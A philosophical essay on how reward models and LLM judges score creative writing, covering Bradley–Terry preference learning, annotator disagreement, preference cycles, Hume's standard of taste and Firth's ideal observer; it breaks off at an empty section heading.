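# What makes one AI judgment of taste better than another

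## Reward models and the standards they could be held to

A reward model is an AI model that scores another AI model's outputs. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of outputs, then use its scores to train the other model, such as a chatbot, to produce outputs that score well. For mathematics and programming, they can often use a checker instead, which verifies a proof or runs code against tests. No such checker exists for stories, images or research ideas, so the score stands in for somebody's judgment of how good the thing is. Philosophers have long asked what could make such a judgment correct, usually in discussions of taste.

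*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of language models as judges of fiction, used the prompt "Write a very short story about the last phone call ever made". In one possible story, an operator at a closing telephone exchange connects an old man to his sister. They talk about a dog they had as children, and the line dies halfway through her sentence. Another story might take the form of the exchange's fault log, a list of times and line numbers. The reader has to work out from the gaps that the engineer keeping it has been ringing home and getting no answer. One AI judge might pick the first story because it is clear and moving, while another might pick the second because it is original. Is either judge right?

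The stories are imaginary, but real AI judges disagree this much. Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested reward models on pairs of texts that trained annotators had already ranked. On English fiction, one model matched the annotators' ranking 89.6% of the time and another 49.0%, so the two models must have disagreed on at least 40.6% of the pairs.

Misreading explains less of this disagreement than one might expect. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 language models compared 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and vividness. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given attribute. That figure excludes two models with a severe bias toward one position, and agreement was considerably lower on some important attributes, such as factual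 accuracy. In one case, a user asks which kind of stand mixer to buy. One answer is short and practical, and the other is a comic complaint about a mixer that ends up being about jobs and relationships. All seven human raters found the practical answer more concise and the comic one more vivid and better told. But they split three to three on which they preferred, with one abstaining, and the 21 models split ten to eleven. Closer reading would not obviously settle such a dispute, because the two sides already agree on how the answers differ.

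### From choices to scores

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the usual recipe. Annotators, the people whose choices serve as training labels, see a prompt and two responses to it and pick one. Engineers then take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number, the score r, for any text it reads. Training adjusts the network until chosen texts tend to score higher than rejected ones. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

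P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores. A score of 3.2 therefore can't be interpreted without another score to compare it with.

For each labelled pair, the training loss is −ln P(chosen over rejected). If the model scores the chosen text 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen text 2 points below, the loss is 2.13. Each label pushes the score gap toward the chosen text with a force equal to the probability the model gave the opposite choice, so a label the model already predicts barely changes the gap.

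Developers use the scores in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. A simpler method is rejection sampling. As Lambert describes it in *Lecture 2*, developers generate ten to thirty or more responses per prompt, keep the ones that score best, and train the chatbot on those. They can also skip the extra training and show the user the best-scoring response. When only the top response is kept, the size of its lead makes no difference.

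Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". That seems fair, and what the formula approximates matters a lot for taste.

### Judges that write out their reasons

Some reward models produce prose along with, or instead of, a number. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a generative reward model as one that reads two texts, writes a comparison, and ends with a verdict for A or B. Developers who need a number can take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that verdict. An LLM judge is cheaper because it is a general language model instructed to compare or grade, with no special training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, counts LLM judges as the most common generative reward models. The two terms are still worth keeping separate, because a specially trained model gets much of its taste from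 identifiable labels, whereas an LLM judge's taste comes from its general training and its prompt.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) prints a prompt for comparing short fiction. The prompt describes the model as an expert judge of creative writing and lists eight criteria, including originality, coherence, plot and the avoidance of clichés, with a warning that longer and more complicated stories are not necessarily better. The last criterion is "Overall preference". A widely copied prompt for judging chatbots, which Lambert reproduces, instructs the model to be impartial and as objective as possible. Neither prompt contains any weights. The operator story probably wins on coherence and the fault log on originality, so the judge has to decide how much each quality should count. Philosophers have proposed expertise and impartiality as qualities of the ideal critic, but naming them in a prompt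 doesn't give them to the model.

Written reasons are weak evidence that these judges chose well, although they make the judges look more like critics than a bare number does. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Judging the Justification* that a model can reach the correct verdict through an unsound justification, so they also train models on the quality of the justification. It is unclear whether reasoning improves verdicts on creative writing at all. *LitBench* (2025) found that it lowered accuracy, but the best model that Ying and colleagues tested reasons before giving its verdict.

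A more basic worry is whether a judge is consistent. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested three LLM judges on the same pairs of chatbot responses in both orders. Swapping the order reversed 24% to 45% of the verdicts, depending on the model. When only the output format changed, one judge agreed with its own earlier answers on just 47.2% of items. We don't need a theory of taste to reject a judge that prefers the operator story only when it comes first, but we do need some other standard to choose between two consistent judges.

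### Two examples of what a score leaves out

Suppose 100 annotators compare the operator story (A) with the fault log (B), and 60 choose A. Training settles where the pushes from the labels cancel. If p is the probability that the model gives to A, then each of the 60 labels for A pushes the gap up by 1 − p, and each of the 40 labels for B pushes it down by p. The two sides balance when 60(1 − p) = 40p, which makes p = 0.6. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap gives

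r(A) − r(B) = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41

Two different populations can produce this gap of 0.41. In a divided population, 60 people always prefer A and 40 always prefer B. In a wavering population, each of the 100 people picks A 60% of the time. Asking everyone a second time would distinguish the two populations, because the divided raters would all repeat their answers, while the wavering raters would repeat theirs only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

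*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects a choice but isn't available to the model "hidden context". This includes both who the rater is and the rater's momentary wavering. Both enter the training data only through the overall probability that raters choose response A over response B. Collecting more pairs of the same sort may not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices.

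The difference is large for the people involved. If everybody wavers, a chatbot that always writes like A gives each person something they like slightly more often than not, but if the population is divided, the same 40 people get the version they like less every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most feedback favors other content over information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, with a small benefit for the majority and a large loss for the students who needed the grant.

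The second example needs a third story, C, and three equal groups of raters who rank the stories in rotated orders.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, and together the majorities form a cycle. To reproduce them, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by ln 2, or about 0.69. No set of scores can do this, because the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero and these add up to 2.08.

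The best a Bradley–Terry model can do is give the three stories equal scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if the training data cover all pairs evenly, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the alternatives. Each story here beats one rival two thirds of the time and the other one third of the time, so each averages one half. The model therefore predicts even odds for every pair, although one story in each pair wins two thirds of the time. This error would be easy to miss in the training statistics, because the average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.64 for a model free to predict each pair separately.

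In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) work through the same cycle with three people ranking three colors. They point out that, because training is noisy, one option would probably end up with a slightly higher score by accident, and the chatbot would then learn to favor it. They would prefer a system that gives each option a third of the time. In another of their examples, three people out of five prefer blue to red, so blue wins a direct comparison. If green is added, and the three who prefer blue rank it last while the other two rank it second, behind red, the Borda totals are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green. Red now gets the top score, though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. In the same way, a story's score can depend on which other stories it was compared with.

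How often cycles arise among real readers is less clear. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that under general preferences the chance of a cycle approaches one as the pool of annotators grows. Cycles should be rarer among readers who roughly agree on a ranking, and most people do prefer a competent story to a garbled one. However common cycles are, scoring each text with a single number assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes.

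### What accuracy measures

Developers usually test a reward model on labelled pairs that they held out of training. The model's accuracy is the share of those pairs on which it gives the higher score to the text the annotators chose. Suppose the judge that likes the operator story gets 90% on such a test and the judge that likes the fault log gets 50%. The first judge is then better at predicting these annotators' choices. We can conclude that it has better taste only if we also assume that the annotators chose rightly, and the test can't show that they did because it uses their choices as the correct answers.

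The choice of annotators can also change a judge's score. Jha took 2,885 comparisons of chatbot responses on which two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did two screened experts. On 9.2% of them, about 265 comparisons, the crowdworkers and the experts picked opposite winners. A judge that matched one group perfectly would get all of those wrong on a test built from the other group's labels. The 2,885 comparisons were the easy ones, since Jha had excluded any on which either pair of raters was split.

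Cao and colleagues kept each model's attribute comparisons fixed and changed only how much each attribute counted toward the final verdict, fitting the weights separately to each of 17 sets of reference labels. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 models improved, even though their comparisons of the texts were no better than before. The label sets also differed in which responses they marked as better. In one, the wordier response tended to be preferred, and in another, the less wordy one. Adjusting a judge to agree more with one set can therefore make it agree less with another, so whether its accuracy rises or falls depends on which set the developer uses.

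The labels are still useful, and accuracy is a good measure of prediction. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is right to separate preference labels from mathematical ones. Anyone can show that an answer key giving 54 for 7 × 8 is wrong without asking who wrote it, but it is hard to say how anyone would show that the label "fault log" on the phone-call stories is wrong. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, concludes that the reliability of anyone who evaluates creative writing, human or machine, depends on a consensus that doesn't always exist. Even if everyone in the pool agreed, they could all share the same blind spot.

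### Whose verdict could count

To call a label or a score mistaken, one needs a standard that it falls short of. There are six main candidates.

- The actual user: the better verdict is the one that matches what the person who asked for the story in fact likes.
- The average rater: it is the one that a typical member of some pool of annotators would give, which is roughly what an ordinary reward model predicts.
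- The expert: it is the one that people with training and experience in the art would give, such as editors or teachers of writing.
- The true judge: it is the joint verdict of critics with good sense, fine perception, practice, wide comparison and no prejudice, as the Scottish philosopher David Hume proposed in 1757.
- The ideal observer: it is the reaction of an imagined spectator who knows all the facts and favors nobody, and that reaction fixes what is good for everyone.
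- The idealized advisor: it is the advice of an imagined version of the particular user, better informed and free of errors in reasoning, and that advice fixes what is good for that user.

These standards can easily favor different stories. A mourner who wants something to read aloud at a grandmother's funeral likes the story about the operator, and most raters may well agree. An editor who has read two hundred stories that end on a dead line prefers the fault log. After reading those two hundred stories, the mourner might agree with the editor, or might still want the operator story for the funeral.

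The question "which is better?" is ambiguous, because it can be about what a reader likes or about what is good. A reader who says "I like it" is reporting a reaction. If one reader likes the fault log and another doesn't, they haven't contradicted each other, any more than two people who take their coffee differently. Someone who says "It is good" implies that a reader who sees nothing in the story is missing something, and can be asked for reasons. Philosophers call this second kind of claim a judgment of taste. People make the distinction all the time, when they admit to enjoying a trashy novel or say that they admired a film but were bored by it.

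Training data mostly lose the distinction between enjoying a text and judging it good. An annotator who picks A because it was more fun and an annotator who picks A because it was better written produce the same label. Instructions can steer annotators toward one kind of verdict or the other. Ying and colleagues clearly asked for a judgment of taste when they had annotators score texts on a scale whose top grade meant work fit for publication. The prompt from *Rubric Curriculum RL* lists seven items about the writing and how well it fits the task, then one about preference, and it is unclear which kind of verdict it produces.

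Judgments of taste raise a further question, which is whether a verdict tracks a story's quality or constitutes it. An opinion poll can be wrong because it tracks support that exists apart from the poll. An election constitutes its result, since winning means getting the most votes, apart from fraud and miscounting. A judge of stories is like the poll if a story's quality exists apart from anyone's verdict, and like the election if the right judge's verdict is what makes the story good. In the second case, there is no separate quality for that judge to be wrong about.

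A reward model is clearly a kind of poll of its annotators, and it can get their preferences wrong. It is harder to say whether the annotators' choices are themselves a poll, which measures how good the stories are, or an election, which decides it. The mathematics can't settle this, because the Bradley–Terry model fits the 60-to-40 split equally well if the stories have no quality beyond what people happen to like. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the model in the standard way, with a hidden "true" reward that choices reveal imperfectly, which makes the choices sound like a poll, but a good fit is no evidence that such a reward exists.

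If the two AI judges are trying to track the same quality, they cannot both be right about which story has more of it, and a better critic might in principle find out which judge is wrong. If a story's quality for a user consists in that user liking it, both verdicts can be correct for different readers, and a judge can be wrong only about what a reader likes. Readers themselves could then never be wrong about a story. Many people find that hard to accept, if only because they now think some of the stories they used to enjoy are bad.

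Theories based on a true judge, an ideal observer or an idealized advisor all allow that readers can be wrong, because they give authority to the reactions people would have under better conditions rather than to their actual reactions. This step is known as idealization, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer about the phone-call stories. Two equally well-placed judges might disagree about them, and if quality consists in what such judges would conclude, no further fact determines which of them is mistaken.

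## Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume tries to keep two common views about taste that seem to contradict each other. The first is that beauty lies in the feelings of the reader or viewer. A feeling, or "sentiment", refers to nothing outside itself, so it can't be false. If a thousand people each give a different height for a mountain, at most one of them is right, but if they each feel differently about a poem, they all really have those feelings, and none of them seems entitled to correct the rest.

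The second view is that some verdicts are absurd. Hume says that ranking John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, level with John Milton is like claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He notices that people call all tastes equal when two works are close in merit and forget the principle when the gap is large. The operator story and the fault log may well be close enough in merit that neither AI judge is being absurd. A judge that preferred a garbled draft to either would be harder to defend.

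A strong sense that a verdict is absurd isn't always reliable, though. Hume thought it just as ridiculous to call John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison, but many readers today would put Bunyan first.

### From feelings to a standard

Hume connects the two views through human nature. He thinks some qualities please people, and others displease them, because of how human minds work. He compares beauty to color, which he takes to exist only in the mind of the person seeing it. Yet everyone calls the color that a healthy eye sees in daylight the object's real color. In the same way, if people whose minds are in good order largely agree in their feelings about a work, we can learn from their agreement how beautiful it is.

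Hume's evidence that people share these dispositions is what later writers call the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased readers in Paris and London. Fashion, envy and authority can raise or sink a reputation for a while, but they change from one place and period to the next. A work that keeps pleasing people through those changes probably does so because of something in the work.

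Hume uses a story from *Don Quixote* to explain why people disagree so much even though their minds are so alike. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza, Quixote's squire, taste wine from a cask with an excellent reputation. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

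The kinsmen could taste things that the bystanders couldn't. Hume calls this ability delicacy, one of the five traits of a true judge. The kinsmen would have been equally good tasters if nobody had emptied the cask, but their skill would have been harder to prove. Each of them also missed what the other tasted, which is a reason to consult more than one good taster.

- Delicacy is the ability to notice small qualities in a work, even among many others, and to feel the pleasure or displeasure that they naturally cause.
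- Practice is long experience of an art. It includes going back to the same work several times, because a first reading is hurried and confused.
- Comparison is knowledge of many works of different quality. Someone who knows only crude ballads will probably admire them too much.
- Freedom from prejudice means setting aside friendship, rivalry and the habits of one's own time, and taking up the point of view that the work calls for.
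- Good sense is the ability to reason about how the parts of a work fit together and how well they serve its purpose.

Hume thinks people with all five traits are rare, and he says their joint verdict is the standard of taste. He is less clear about whether their verdict is evidence of a work's beauty or what makes the work beautiful. On the most natural reading, it is evidence of what human minds in good order are disposed to enjoy. Beauty then depends on human minds in general but not on any particular critic's opinion, so even a very good critic can be wrong about it.

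### Is the definition circular?

A familiar objection is that Hume defines good art by good judges and good judges by good art. *Not Circular* (Windsor 2023) quotes the philosopher Peter Kivy's 1967 version, in which good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five traits, and critics with the five traits are those who approve good works. If the objection is right, people need to know which works are good before they can identify the good critics.

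The philosopher Jeffrey Wieand pointed out that this is only a problem of finding the judges. Their verdicts could make things beautiful even if nobody knew who the judges were. As Windsor replies, such a standard would be useless in practice, and we would have no reason to believe it existed.

Most of the traits are fairly easy to check without settling which works are good. Windsor argues that people can recognize good sense and freedom from prejudice outside the arts, and that practice and comparison only require someone to have seen enough works, good and bad. Delicacy is harder to check, because a delicate judge has to respond to the qualities fitted to please or displease. In Hume's story of the wine tasters, the key with a leather thong found in the emptied cask confirms that the wine had leather in it, but not that leather makes wine worse.

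His solution puts the steps in an order that never has to double back:

1. Some works please people in many countries and periods. We can observe this without knowing who the true judges are.
2. By studying those works, people arrive at rules of art, which are generalizations about what pleases and what doesn't.
3. The rules help to show who has delicacy, because a delicate judge notices small instances of those qualities that others miss.
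4. Judges who have delicacy and the other traits can then assess works that have no track record.

Windsor imagines two visitors looking at Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that a disciple's outstretched hand is much too large for its distance from the viewer. The other agrees that this is a flaw and admits to having missed it. If this happens with many paintings, the second visitor has good reason to accept that the first has more delicate taste. The evidence is never conclusive, because odd proportions may be a flaw in an Italian baroque painting but not in a cubist one.

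I.e., the circle is avoidable, but only if the test of time is itself good evidence.

Caravaggio's reputation gives a reason to doubt the test of time. He was out of favor from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth, and historians often credit his revival to one critic, Roberto Longhi. Windsor replies that it doesn't matter who starts the admiration, so long as it becomes general and lasts. That answers the charge of circularity, but if schools teach the works that critics have chosen, lasting admiration partly reflects the critics' influence. Hume also says that the Roman playwright Terence holds an undisputed empire over people's minds, but a few pages later he says that the French and English don't enjoy Terence's *Andria*.

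Hume thinks everybody will agree that these five traits qualify a critic. Windsor doubts this, since people may appreciate some dance music best while intoxicated, when their good sense is weakest. He suggests replacing the single universal standard with many "worlds" of taste, each with its own principles and qualified critics. This is a large concession, but it seems right to me that a good judge of epic poetry needn't be a good judge of dance music.

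Developers can fall into the same circular reasoning when they choose annotators. If they keep the annotators who agree with the others, they learn who is typical of the pool but not who has good taste. Windsor's order of steps suggests a better test. Developers could plant a small flaw in each of several passages that readers have long admired, and see which annotators notice.

### Rules or verdicts

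Hume's rules of art only summarize experience, though he seems to offer them as a second standard alongside the joint verdict. Critics fault the Italian poet Ariosto for mixing comic and serious styles and for repeatedly interrupting his own stories. Hume thinks Ariosto pleases readers in spite of these faults. But he adds that if the supposed faults turned out to be what readers enjoyed, they wouldn't be faults, and the critics would have to change the rule.

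Windsor concludes that the rules are evidence of who the good judges are, while their verdict is the standard itself. Each rule deals with one feature, and someone who knows only that a painted hand is too big knows very little about how good the painting is overall. Galgut (2012), in *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, compares true judges to judges in common-law traditions, where decisions in particular cases help to make the law. Windsor objects that if the judges make the rules, nobody can use the rules to identify the judges. The comparison may survive this objection if the process happens over time, so that people use old rules to identify the judges whose verdicts lead to new ones.

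*The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues instead that the judges' joint verdict is the standard because it allows for their blameless differences, and that they don't need to converge. A list of rules would have trouble allowing for those differences, even if someone could write a complete one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes that Hume never gives a clear example of a rule of taste.

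### Why should anyone else care?

Suppose the true judges exist, we can find them, and they prefer the fault log. Why should that matter to a reader who prefers the operator story? In 2002, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson called this the "real problem" with Hume's standard. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* (2010) explains that he thought other people's verdicts should concern us only if following them would bring us more aesthetic pleasure.

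Levinson's answer relies on works that have lasted. Such works have rewarded so many different people that they will probably reward you too, if you learn how to appreciate them. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, describes Levinson's ideal critics as people who can appreciate those masterpieces fully. Because these critics have shown that they can find the greatest rewards art offers, the less familiar works they recommend are likely to be rewarding as well.

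Wieand thought instead that the judges tell us whether our taste is good or bad, even if we can't do much to change it. *A Psychological Interpretation* answers with the case of women who have four types of color receptor instead of three. They see more differences between colors, but a wall that looks uniform to everyone else may look to them like a patchwork of clashing shades. Other people have no obvious reason to defer to them about paint. Finer perception matters to the rest of us only if it leads to something we could enjoy.

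Levinson's answer therefore works better for readers who are enough like the judges and have time to learn. *A Psychological Interpretation* points out that the judges' verdicts predict a person's enjoyment less well the more people vary. Time matters because someone who wants to explore short fiction has a good reason to try the fault log, while the mourner who needs something to read at a funeral on Friday has much less reason to care what they would enjoy after two years of study.

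Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, describes another drawback. In his example, Oliver loves Proust, the painter Giorgio Morandi and the band Radiohead, and keeps returning to them. Oscar, an ideal critic, offers to perfect Oliver's taste so that he can enjoy everything of aesthetic value. Levinson had worried that people like Oliver would lose their individuality. Riggle doubts this is the real problem, since most of us are pleased to meet someone who shares our taste. In his view, Oliver would instead risk losing his attachment to particular works, much as a person who moves away can lose close friends.

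This is a good objection to making everyone's taste like a true judge's, but Hume never recommended that, as Riggle acknowledges. Oliver can admit that some works are better than his favorites and still love his favorites more. An AI system that always recommended what the judges prefer would ignore the difference between the works that are better and the ones he loves more.

### Prejudice and point of view

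Mason (2001), in *Moral Prejudice and Aesthetic Deformity*, argues that Hume's unprejudiced judge gives up one set of prejudices to take on those of the work's intended audience, and so is closer to a "cultural chameleon" than to an impartial observer. For instance, someone judging a portrait of a couple in ruffs and hooped skirts has to see those clothes as splendid.

Mason distinguishes two ways of judging a portrait from its original audience's point of view. In the third-person way, I work out that the audience would have loved it, and perhaps feel pleased on their behalf. In the first-person way, I imagine my way into their outlook until the portrait itself pleases me. She illustrates the third-person way with her dog's liver treats. They disgust her, but she can tell that a brand is excellent of its kind from how much the dog enjoys it. She thinks Hume requires the first-person way,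 because a true judge has to respond to the work and not merely to other people's responses.

This leads to what Mason calls the moral prejudice dilemma. Hume says he can't enjoy a poem in which vicious conduct is described without disapproval, and shouldn't try to. But a judge who refuses to take up the audience's moral outlook seems prejudiced, and one who takes it up has to set aside sincere moral convictions. Mason replies that Hume distinguishes innocent differences, such as fashions in dress, from moral ones. A judge should accept the innocent differences, but it would be strange to count learning to enjoy cruelty as an achievement of taste.

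Her reply depends on there being a correct moral standard and on the judge knowing what it is, and she acknowledges that it needs Hume's defense of universal morality. Hume's own essay is a warning that someone can be sincerely committed to freedom from prejudice and still not have it. He dismisses the Quran as a "wild and absurd performance", with little sign of having tried to read it as its audience does.

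### When true judges disagree

Hume accepts that some disagreements will remain even when nobody is at fault, because people differ in temperament and belong to different cultures and periods. A reader might prefer the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. Some people like concise writing and others like rich ornament. Hume calls these preferences innocent and says no standard can decide between them.

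Scholars differ on how far Hume's true judges can disagree. According to Mason, differences of temperament affect how much the judges like a work, but they still agree on whether it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wider dispute, in which some scholars take true judges to be perfect, imaginary critics who never disagree, and others take them to be real people with preferences they can't escape. The second reading fits Hume's text better, because he treats whether a particular person has a true judge's traits as a question of fact.

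Blameless disagreement creates a problem for anyone who wants to turn a joint verdict into a score. Suppose ten true judges read the phone-call stories and agree that both are good. Six like tenderness and prefer the operator story, while four like understatement and prefer the fault log. A Bradley–Terry model trained on their choices would give the operator story the same lead of 0.41 that it got from ordinary annotators who split 60 to 40. If the judges' disagreement is blameless, that lead reflects how many judges of each temperament there were, not which story is better.

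Among ordinary readers, a similar split could have a different cause. Some who chose the operator story may have read the fault log as a list of times and numbers, without realizing that the engineer was ringing home. Hume observes that many people can enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out, so we could explain the gaps in the log and ask again. Readers who switch had missed something, while those who now understand the log and still prefer the operator story may have a different temperament. A single round of choices can't separate these two groups.

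### Which traits could an AI judge have?

Good sense is probably the trait an AI judge has the best claim to. Working out why the engineer's log has gaps, or whether an ending suits a funeral, is mostly reasoning. Hume thought a sensible person with experience of an art could nearly always judge its beauty. But he was describing humans, in whom reasoning and feeling usually develop together, and the connection may not hold for a language model.

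Hume thought that practice, meaning repeated attention to a work, makes a critic's own feelings more exact. A large language model has processed far more fiction than anyone could read in a lifetime, but its general training mostly teaches it to predict text. A reward model does practice judging, but if its annotators read carelessly, more practice will only make it better at predicting careless readers' judgments.

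The value of comparison depends on what the judge has compared. A reward model may have learned its scores entirely from pairs of chatbot responses, even though the language model it was built on was exposed to great novels. It would be a little like the listener who has heard only ballads, and could give a very high score to a story that is good only by the standards of chatbot writing.

An AI judge has no friends or rivals among the authors, which removes two of the prejudices that worried Hume, though it can have others. Hume wanted critics to consider only the work in front of them, but the order of the responses often swayed the LLM judges that Jha tested. A prompt can also specify the audience. If the judge then predicts what that audience would like, it is making the third-person kind of judgment that Mason makes about dog treats.

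Delicacy requires both noticing small qualities and feeling pleasure or displeasure at them. An AI judge may do only the first. Developers can test whether it notices small qualities, for instance by planting flaws in good stories, but it is much less clear that a language model feels anything.

### Judge or predictor

If an AI judge has no feelings, it can't be a true judge in Hume's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes sentiment as an irreplaceable part of a Humean judgment of taste. We judge a sunset beautiful because looking at it pleases us, not because we infer its beauty from a list of its features. Knowing a rule about sunsets might let someone predict that pleasure, but the prediction isn't a judgment of beauty.

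A predictor could still be very useful. A device that detects iron and leather in wine, and has a record of how good tasters react to them, might match Sancho's kinsmen on every cask without tasting anything. That would be good enough for sorting casks. But if a group of excellent tasters all tasted a wine carefully and disagreed with the device, we would correct the device.

The difference matters most for new kinds of work. Ariosto's readers could have discovered that they enjoyed his interruptions, even though these broke every existing rule, because they could feel the enjoyment. A predictor trained on earlier verdicts might predict that readers would like something unprecedented, but somebody would have to read it to confirm the prediction. Developers who use an AI judge on original writing therefore need to keep checking it against human readers.

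Giving the AI feelings wouldn't necessarily solve this. Hume bases the standard on how human minds work, and he says each kind of creature has its own sound and defective states. An AI that enjoyed stories for reasons foreign to human readers might be an excellent judge for other AIs, but an AI's pleasure would be evidence about what is good for us only if its taste resembled ours.

### Do rater pools apply Hume's standard?

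Karim (2026) suggests in *Artificial Aesthetics* that training on human feedback is "effectively industrializing Hume's standard", because developers combine the judgments of thousands of raters much as Hume combined the verdicts of true judges. Karim assumes that the raters are experts. Some are, but the method works the same way when they aren't, whereas Hume's standard requires true judges.

The participants in Karim's own experiment show how wide the gap can be. The 117 people had to live in the United States, be at least 18 and have used an AI system before. These requirements are reasonable for a study of what users will pay for, but none of them selects for any of Hume's five traits. The participants didn't train the models, so they aren't evidence of who did, but they are an example of an ordinary online pool that nobody screened for taste.

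They rated responses from four models on clarity, tone, prose quality, conciseness and originality. The responses explained an economic concept, drafted an email to a manager and helped plan a trip. A single underlying factor accounted for 63.2% of the variation in the ratings, and clarity and prose quality contributed to it almost equally. Karim concludes that users see one general quality and don't separate beauty from usefulness.

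This isn't enough to show that the raters lack delicacy, though Hume might have read it that way, since he expected a practiced critic to distinguish each excellence in a work. In an email to a manager, clear prose and good prose may be the same thing, and the four models received broadly similar ratings. The two stand-mixer answers differed far more, and the raters who compared them easily distinguished concise from vivid. Testing whether ordinary raters have delicacy would require texts that are strong in some qualities and weak in others.

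Karim also expects raters to agree if training has captured a universal standard of taste, and to differ if taste is subjective or depends on context. On Hume's account, neither result would settle which is true, because raters who lack practice could all admire the same cliché, and true judges could differ without being at fault.

Adding more raters doesn't correct an oversight they share. Suppose 70% of a population would miss the hidden story in the fault log and choose the operator story for that reason. The share of raters choosing the operator story will usually be within about 9 percentage points of 70% with 100 raters and within about 1 point with 10,000, so the larger pool would still favor it.

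Hume's consensus also forms through persuasion. In his account, people of delicate taste point out what others have missed, and each convert wins over more people, until the better work has a secure reputation. Annotators usually work alone and choose once, so the 30% who understood the fault log never get to explain it to the other 70%. A developer who wanted something closer to a joint verdict could let raters read each other's reasons, reread the stories and choose again. The raters might still disagree, but fewer of them would have missed the point of the story.

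## The impartial ideal observer

Even a very good critic can miss something, as each of Sancho's kinsmen did. The American philosopher Roderick Firth imagined an ideal observer who misses nothing. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), which is about morality rather than art, he proposes that a moral statement such as "X is right" means, roughly, that any ideal observer would react to X in a certain way, for instance with approval.

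The ideal observer doesn't have to exist. On Firth's account, an act can be right even if no such observer ever hears of it, just as a vase can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. But Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, stresses that the observer's approval makes acts right, rather than just reliably identifying acts that are already right.

Firth gave the observer six features.

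| Feature | What it means | What it should remove |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows every fact that isn't itself an ethical one | Ignorance |
| Omnipercipient | Pictures all those facts at once, as vividly as if it were seeing them | Failures of imagination |
| Disinterested | Favors nobody and nothing merely for being that particular person or thing | Partiality |
| Dispassionate | Has no emotions of the kind that distort judgment, such as jealousy | Bias from feeling |
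| Consistent | Reacts in the same way whenever it considers the same case | Whim and mood |
| Normal | Resembles an average human being in all other respects | Inhuman reactions |

The observer can't know ethical facts in advance, because its reactions are supposed to settle what those facts are. Firth required it to know all the other facts, not just the relevant ones, because he thought that a fact is relevant only if it would change an ideal observer's reaction. Using relevance to define the observer would therefore be circular.

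Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, describes a method for identifying relevant facts that Firth credited to the philosopher Richard Brandt. An observer who knows nothing about the case learns the facts one at a time, and those that change its reaction count as relevant. Firth replied that this can make a relevant fact look irrelevant. If the observer doesn't know that a man was engaged to one woman, it won't disapprove of a broken promise when it learns that he has married another. Campbell proposes trying the facts in every possible order and counting a fact as relevant if it changes the observer's reaction in any of them.

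Facts about stories combine in the same way. Suppose one of the numbers in the fault log is the engineer's home number. That fact explains the whole story, but only to a reader who has noticed how often the number comes up.

### Can anyone know its reactions?

Kawall thinks we can predict an ideal observer's reactions without being omniscient ourselves, just as biologists can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. Kawall also thinks that objecting to Firth's theory because nobody is omniscient confuses an explanation of what makes acts right, which Firth was giving, with advice to make decisions by pretending to know everything.

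An omniscient observer's view of a white lie might depend on something we would never think of, such as the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. Kawall replies that nobody has given us a reason to take this possibility seriously, and that knowledge doesn't require certainty.

This reply works well for his example of torture, which informed and decent people already condemn. It helps much less with the phone-call stories, on which careful readers may well disagree. Nobody can check a prediction about an ideal observer by watching one, either, as biologists can check their predictions by watching bats. The best available substitute is to give actual readers more information, remove their obvious biases, and see which way their verdicts change.

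### When two ideal observers disagree

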